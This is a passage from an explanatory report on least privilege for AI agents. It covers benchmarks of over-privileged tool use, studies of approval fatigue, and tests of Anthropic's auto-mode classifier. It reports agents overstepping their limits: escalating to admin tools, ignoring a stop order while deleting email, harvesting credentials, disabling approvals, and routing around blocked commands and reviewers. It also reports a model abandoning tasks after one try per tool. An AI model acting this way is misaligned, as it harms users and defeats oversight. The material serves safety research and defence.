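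A delay can help with messages as it does with deletions. If an email system holds an agent's messages for ten minutes, the user can cancel one before it is sent, but only if someone notices in time that it contains private information. For data that would do serious harm if leaked, it is safer to remove one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" beforehand.

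## Whether models choose the lesser privilege by themselves

The controls in the previous sections block an action, delay it or make it reversible. An agent may also leave a permission unused because the model judges that the task does not need it. Suppose an agent has to correct one customer's address. With a database login that can change only addresses, it cannot delete the customer's record, whatever command the model issues. If the login allows everything, the record is safe only as long as the model chooses suitable commands.

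When a model chooses the lesser privilege by itself, it is less likely to use its authority harmfully, though its effective authority stays the same. Every operator depends on this restraint to some extent, because an agent usually has several permitted ways to complete a task. Progent and similar systems restrict which tools an agent may call, and the model chooses among the permitted ones.

### A choice among tools that all work

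*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios, to study that choice. Each scenario contains a user's request and six tools, any one of which is enough to carry it out. Three lower-privilege tools do so in the ordinary way, and three higher-privilege tools do so with more authority, for example by using an administrator's account or skipping a check. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool is enough by itself, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one.

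The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool works. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, in which it can retry, switch to another tool or stop.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B first called a tool that submits enrolments through an adviser, and received an error message with a request to retry. Instead of retrying or trying the other two lower-privilege tools, it used an administrator's tool that forced the entry through and bypassed the usual constraints.

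The over-privileged use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls a higher-privilege tool within five turns, before it has tried every lower-privilege tool. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small enough to run on a laptop. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a cloud service, had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 42.9% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Yang and colleagues suggest that during troubleshooting a powerful tool looks like a legitimate response to a fault. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because Grok's rate was higher (46.8%) on media tasks such as publishing an article.

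### What a temporary fault changes

GPT-5.2 used a higher-privilege tool in 53 of 544 scenarios (9.7%). It did so as its first action in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues conclude that repeated failure makes escalation more likely. The counts alone do not prove this, because they do not include how often the agent reached each stage.

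Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and also ran a version without faults on the three smallest. The two small Qwen models used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios without faults, compared with 56.6% and 63.4% with faults.

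The rerun also showed a weakness in the measure. It does not count an agent as over-privileged if the agent tries each lower-privilege tool once and then escalates, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Kimi K2.5's over-privileged use rate was 18.0%, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5% in the rerun but completed only 19.9% of the requests. It usually tried the three lower-privilege tools once each, stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful ones. This is safe, but it might frustrate a user whose request needed only a second attempt.

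Results for individual models are rough. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 12.9% in the rerun, far below the original 55.9%, and often called tools that did not exist. All the tools and faults were simulated, and newer models have replaced many of those tested.

### Instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues also told agents to follow least privilege and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. Agents then used over-privileged tools less often, but the reduction was smaller once lower-privilege tools had failed.

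Parkinson and colleagues compared the same instruction with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels resemble the prices in elastic least privilege, which three of these researchers had proposed earlier, but no budget enforced them in this experiment. The table shows the combined effect of the instruction and the labels.

| Model | Over-privileged use rate | Any use of a higher-privilege tool | Completed without one |
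|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 16.2% | 70.4% → 63.4% | 6.4% → 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 87.7% → 67.5% | 11.8% → 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

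On the first five models, the over-privileged use rate fell by more than two-thirds, but the agents still used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39% to 68% of scenarios. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed escalation. For example, when the task was to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B with no guidance tried one lower-privilege tool and then escalated. With labels, it tried all three before escalating. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

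As a control, the researchers replaced the privilege labels with notes about each tool's typical response time. On DeepSeek-v3.2, these irrelevant notes raised the rate of over-privileged tool use from 18.6% to 30.7%. An operator cannot anticipate every such detail in a real system, so a model that rarely used over-privileged tools in testing may use them more often after a small change to its tools.

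Wrong labels are another danger. On the two small Qwen models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the costs were random. This tolerance is useful, but it suggests that a model may also follow a misleading label. Someone who controls a tool's description could label a powerful tool with a low cost.

### "Confirm before acting"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

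Both the original instruction and the order to stop worked only if the model obeyed them. The agent's access to the mailbox allowed deletion, so nothing else prevented it. If a harness had required approval for the deletion tool, the agent could not have deleted the first email until she approved. A token without permission to delete would have prevented any deletion. Cancelling the agent's token would also have stopped it more reliably than another message, although some emails might already have been gone.

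Yan concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running. The PocketOS agent's instructions failed similarly. Yan reports the inbox case only briefly and secondhand, so it does not show how often instructions fail.

### Limits written into a skill

Some operators put limits in a skill, a reusable document that tells an agent how to do a type of task and which actions are in scope. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including several newer than those in ToolPrivBench, would stay within such limits.

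In the first test, a model had to choose one of 20 skills for a request about email, online shopping or files. In the second, it received the right skill and had to choose tools from a list of 56 or 62. The researchers gave every skill and tool a privilege level, but did not show the models these levels or tell them to prefer lower ones.

The models failed the first test on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary. In the second, they chose excessive tools for 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate on ToolPrivBench, did so for 56.0%. Li and colleagues report failure rates as high as 96% on requests close to the limits stated in the skill.

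Much of the gap between the two benchmarks probably comes from their definitions. FORTIS counts an answer as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a read-only one. The models also only listed the tools they would use and did not run them. Even so, the results give operators little reason to assume that a model will treat the scope written in a skill as binding.

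### Training a model to hold back

Training an agent to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach it to use less privilege. Yang and colleagues tested one such training method, AgentAlign, on two small models. On Ministral-8B, it cut a score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the over-privileged use rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score also fell sharply, but the over-privileged use rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests gives a model little guidance about which tool to use for a harmless one, such as enrolling a student.

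They then trained three small Qwen models specifically to prefer lower privilege. The models first learned from 1,994 example runs, and then practised in simulated scenarios with roughly these rewards:

- 1 for completing the task with lower-privilege tools alone
- 0.3 for trying all three lower-privilege tools before any higher one, but not completing the task with them alone
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool too early
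- 0.1 for other outcomes.

Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0% after training. The post-training rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of that model trained to reason at length. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

The training scenarios did not overlap with the benchmark, but they had the same pattern of faults, in which the first call fails and the second works, so the models may have partly learned to retry in this setting. The best of the three models still escalated too early in almost one scenario in five.

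### Credentials that nobody granted

Benchmarks such as ToolPrivBench give the agent a fixed list of tools. In real work, an agent can also find credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. Developers have reported this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, showed misaligned behaviour about as rarely as its predecessor overall, but was more often "overly agentic" when operating a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as observing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use.

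*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model obtaining credentials by inspecting the memory of running programs. According to *Section 4a* of the summary, Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals, which would make these incidents overreach.

An agent may also use a credential because it misunderstands where it is. SecurityWeek describes a misconfigured security exercise in which Opus 4.6 reached a real company's system and mistook it for part of the exercise. It found a password there and used it to gain administrator access. It had earlier tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup stopped it from doing so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes agents that used other organisations' exposed credentials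 in their attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

OpenAI also looked for such behaviour in ordinary programming work. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and simulated how two models would have continued them. Another model then flagged misconduct. GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials.

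In one of the serious cases, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every action available in its connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

### The case for trained restraint

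OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, a model's tendency to behave as intended, as the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour. A good argument for this view is that access control cannot stop an agent from misusing permissions its task needs, and an operator cannot write a rule for every shortcut an agent might discover.

OpenAI tested one such unwritten limit with very difficult hacking exercises. It hid a second copy of each answer in the systems around the exercise, which the agent was not supposed to attack, and no rule mentioned the copy. Sol mounted a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, though its training penalises cheating in general.

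Astra also did better on other tests:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Receives a serious flag in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

When OpenAI added written instructions about when to ask for confirmation, the workplace figures fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Astra's figure without the instructions was lower than Sol's with them.

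The developer ran these tests on its own product, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed these signs, so recognition probably does not explain the whole improvement. However, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of recognition in over 40% of Astra's runs at high reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own short evaluation were not substantial evidence in either direction.

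Other evidence suggests that models still follow written limits more reliably than unwritten ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not match its behaviour on real systems.

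Even a low failure rate adds up when agents do a lot of work. Astra received 34 serious flags in the 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one in 1,600. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would see about six a day. OpenAI's examples of this severity include deleting data from cloud storage without approval and disabling monitoring systems.

That may be acceptable in a development environment that the team can rebuild in an hour, but it is much too high where one error could destroy the only copy of customers' records. There, the operator needs a credential that cannot delete them, however reliable the model has been. OpenAI required isolation, monitoring and a period of restricted internal use in addition to Astra's training.

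## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

Even a well-trained model sometimes takes an action its user would have refused, so many harnesses use approval prompts, which let a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

Approval leaves the agent's credentials as they are. It adds a person's judgement before the agent uses them, which protects the system only if that person:

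- reads the request
- understands what the action will do
- is willing to refuse it.

Suppose a developer reads 70% of the dangerous requests she receives, understands 80% of those she reads, and refuses 90% of those she understands. She stops only about half of the dangerous requests (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though none of these invented rates sounds alarming by itself.

### Whether people read the request

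Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. It blames approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentages alone do not prove this, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Researchers have therefore asked developers how they handle the prompts.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%), so the developers took some account of risk.

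Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can read every line of a finished change and still not learn that the agent deleted a database while making it, because the deletion may not appear in the code.

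Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of concerning practices, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These associations suggest that warnings alone will not fix the problem, though they do not show that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless.

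Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest may find it hard to determine later what they approved, unless the harness keeps its own record.

The 64% figure calls for some caution. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly. Developers also count towards the 64% if they are lenient about just one type of action, and approving web access without a close look may be reasonable.

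For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and answering every request exhausting, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

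About three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Respondents may have overstated how careful they are, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

### Whether the requests were harmless anyway

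We can learn very little about the reviewers from the 97% approval rate, because perhaps 97% of the requests deserved approval. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is a much better measure, but calculating it requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

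Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

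The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

Anthropic had an interest in these figures because it published them to support replacing manual approval with its own automated review. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. Developers guarding their own databases would probably catch more of such commands, but the true rate would have to be almost four times higher for them to catch even half.

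The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is weaker evidence of inattention, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design. It does show that the same users readily say no when they have an opinion.

People approved most of the plainly dangerous requests, so the approval prompt is not a reliable safeguard, even though the high overall approval rate can be explained by most requests being harmless.

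### Whether people understand the effect

Even an attentive reader may not be able to tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which many programmers use to remove the files from an earlier build and build again. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, defines what "clean" removes. In one project it deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. The approval prompt shows the same text in both cases, so the developer would have to open the Makefile to know the difference.

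Alexey Grigorev faced the same problem with "terraform destroy", whose effect depended on a state file he had not noticed the agent replace.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose showing the reviewer what the command has done. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there, without network access, and records the files the command reads and changes and any connections it attempts.
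3. It condenses the record into a short report, which a language model compares with the user's request.
4. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one case, a script whose name suggested a dependency check opened a credentials file and tried to contact outside computers, neither of which was apparent from the command.

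The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool that looked ordinary deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions.

The reviewer in these tests was a model, so they don't show how well people would use such reports. Caper also cannot rehearse the deletions that matter most. It can undo changes only inside the container, so it has to keep commands from reaching a database at a cloud provider, which it could not restore.

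Developers may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents reported taking. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents only partly or not at all. One had approved a request expecting a particular action, but the agent did something else.

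### Whether people are willing to refuse

Yan made each action much easier to understand by describing it in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The study, run in August 2026, analysed 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards.

The assistant took 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, or reading bank transactions to help with the trip's budget. Participants used one of three designs:

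- With per-action approval, they allowed or refused every action.
- With automated review, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.
- With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These rules then applied throughout the day.

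A standing rule seems attractive because the user makes a considered decision once, before the interruptions begin. In this experiment it protected people less.

| Result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

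After statistical adjustment, participants with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those with per-action approval, and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed the required actions at high rates in all three designs.

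Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. They did not reliably save time, because participants also had to write the rules, though the time spent writing them would matter less over weeks of use.

The protection was weak mainly because most of the rules left the decision to an approval prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

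Choosing "ask" was understandable for categories that mixed useful and unwanted actions. A person who never allows spending cannot have the assistant book the ride to the airport. But none of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach. Participants could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category.

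Participants also approved actions they had said they would not want when shown them as examples before the simulated day. When participants had answered "never" to an overreach action but later left it to an "ask" rule, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. This casts some doubt on the firm limits that people describe in surveys. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator access.

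Participants also did poorly when a model reviewed actions first. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46.1% of them.

### Why the approval rates are not a causal result

When asked about an overreach action, participants with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with per-action approval. This comparison cannot establish that writing rules makes people more permissive.

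Everyone with per-action approval saw all seven overreach requests, while participants with standing rules saw only the requests covered by their own "ask" rules. Those most opposed to an action could block it with "never", so they were not counted among the people prompted. Of the 23 people who saw the prompt for reading private messages, 17 (74%) approved it. Ten others had already blocked the action, and two had allowed it in advance. The assistant therefore read private messages for 19 of the 35 participants with standing rules (54%), compared with 35% of those with per-action approval.

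Part of the gap in approval rates therefore comes from who saw the prompts. The comparison of blocked overreach avoids this problem because it counts every participant. Its smaller weakness is that 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined in a later round that assigned everyone to that design. When Yan used only the original, randomly assigned participants, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those participants had standing rules.

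It is unclear why standing rules did worse. People who have just written rules may assume that the rules cover the dangerous cases, but the experiment did not test this. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result applies to each design as a whole rather than to any single feature.

The simulation also put nobody's money or messages at risk, and overreach is not always harmful. With per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. A substantial minority approved even the more intrusive actions. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a design protects users.

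### Approval under pressure, and what a refusal means

Deadlines also make people less willing to refuse. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of what the agent produced. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

Repeated approval is weak evidence of what a person wants. Some researchers propose systems that learn from a user's past answers and then decide on the user's behalf. If the user was tired or hurried when giving those answers, such a system would keep applying careless decisions indefinitely.

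Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce the user's limits either. An interviewee debugging with Codex refused several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new method respected his limits. Looking for another way is usually helpful, but a harness records only that the user refused one action, while the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

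### Review by a second model

If people approve too readily, a model could answer the prompts instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced such a system as a preview in March, and it became generally available in July. According to Soldani, auto mode is now the default on every plan, and a project's own settings cannot turn it on.

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

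1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow allow rules cover. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material at length before deciding.

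The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier to allow a dangerous action, and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching it directly. But the classifier also lacks some relevant facts. For example, it would receive "make clean && make" without the output of any earlier command that displayed the Makefile. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

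When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test | Error measured | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions inside Anthropic | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
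| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable by removing nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such dangerous actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

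### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for work on servers and software releases. Each makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

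Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Some of them got through because the classifier did not review edits to files inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. For example, when the usual command-line program was unavailable, the agent got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

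Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it is informative about one kind of mistake, in which an agent applies a vague request too widely. A better classifier would not close the gap for project files. If an agent edits a live system's configuration inside the project folder, and another program acts on the file before anyone reverts the edit, it can cause damage that version control will not reverse.

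The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. When Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding work, auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to cases where an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help.

### Comparing the model with the person

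In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, so an inattentive second reviewer adds almost nothing.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that affected production or was similarly serious, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

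Inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. A tired person might easily have approved it, since the request did concern billing access.

The evidence favours auto mode over the way people typically answer prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review by someone who knows the system. When Anthropic first published auto mode's error rates, it said that a user who reviews every action carefully might lose some safety by switching. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

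Like training, a classifier leaves the agent's authority unchanged, so the operator still needs narrow credentials wherever one missed action would be unacceptable.

### Who decides when no prompt appears

A user may not know whether a person or a model is making the decisions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June.

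The researchers found that the commercial agents tended towards two extremes. Some constantly asked for approval, which gives users control but wears them out. Others let a model decide, with little explanation and few ways for users to influence it. For example, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered. The researchers found no way to set permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

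The clearest problem was in the Claude chatbot. Users could set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes inferred that the user had already consented. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely. Creating a draft is a minor action, but the setting did not work as its name implied.

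Codex presented the same feature more openly. Its automatic reviewer was a separate setting, off by default, although turning it on applied it to every tool in the session. The researchers could observe only the products' outward behaviour, and these products change quickly, so some details may already be out of date.

The research proposals had different weaknesses. Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities:

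- little effort for the user
- permission rules with a precise formal meaning
- enforcement by ordinary program code, or by the user's own decision, without relying on a model's judgement.

Each proposal addressed at least one of these, but none fully achieved all three. Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters because people give some permissions in haste and regret them. Most of the commercial agents did allow this, but in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way to withdraw access to a folder within an existing session, and reopening an old session restored the access.

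### Prompts that people can answer well

Sandboxes and narrow credentials make many approval prompts unnecessary, which would leave people more attention for the rest. But the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts will not be enough.

The content of the prompt probably matters as well. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) less often approved four risky types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to production settings. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely, but a diff also gives a reviewer something concrete to check. For a deletion, the prompt could show which resources are affected, whether they belong to production, and how long the user has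 to restore them. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and asking for extra confirmation when it is not.

Standing rules need to settle more decisions in advance. Yan suggests that an interface could show, before someone chooses "ask", which actions would trigger prompts and how often. It could also offer narrower rules. For example, a user who keeps approving messages to one colleague could allow messages to that person and still require approval for anyone else. Requiring the user to confirm each proposed rule would keep habitual clicks from being treated as deliberate choices. For reversible actions, the agent could continue after a short countdown unless the user cancels.

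Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to say how far a refusal extends. An agent told "do not open my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, so a user may need to say "do nothing that requires my password" instead. Replacing the password and keeping the new one out of the agent's reach has much the same effect and does not depend on the agent interpreting the refusal correctly.

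## Why operators widen access over time

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can stop them by giving the agent more access. If people keep adding access for good reasons and nobody takes it back, the agent ends up with far more than its current work needs. This build-up is called privilege creep.

Access creep is different from access that was too broad from the start. The two look the same at any one moment, so telling them apart requires comparing the same agent's access at two dates. A safer default prevents an overly broad start but doesn't stop people from adding grants later.

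None of the incidents in earlier sections clearly shows creep. At Replit and in the Opus 5 case, the agent could change live data from the start. The PocketOS token comes closest, since it stayed valid long after the domain work, but it covered the whole account from the day Crane created it. The evidence for creep therefore comes mainly from how people change their settings.

### From one blocked task to lasting access

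Suppose a coding agent has a GitHub token that can read and write one repository.

1. While repairing a build, the agent finds that it cannot read a library in a second, private repository.
2. The developer wants the build finished and replaces the token with a classic one that covers all 20 repositories the developer can reach.
3. The build passes. The developer moves on to other work and leaves the new token in the settings file.
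4. Three months later the agent is only summarising issues, but it can still change the code in all 20 repositories.

By the earlier count, the second step raised the agent's access from 40 tool-repository pairs to 800, although it needed only one more. The developer probably did not want to grant the other 759, but creating a narrower token would have meant working out exactly which permission was missing.

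The extra access lasts because nothing draws attention to it. Somebody investigates when a missing permission stops an agent's work, but an unneeded permission leaves everything working as before. Parkinson and colleagues likewise observe that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it.

Access can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. A classic GitHub token covers any repository its owner joins later, and a cloud role that allows every action also allows any the provider adds. Customers of the main cloud platforms could grant more than 40,000 different permissions according to Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, and 51,000 according to its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. An administrator who had every permission and used 400 of them would have gone from using about 1% to less than 0.8%, with no change in the job.

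### What "always allow" leaves behind

Many approval prompts let the user allow an action once or grant standing permission for it. If a user grants standing permission for a command that the agent runs 30 times a day, that one approval covers about 6,600 runs in a working year of 220 days.

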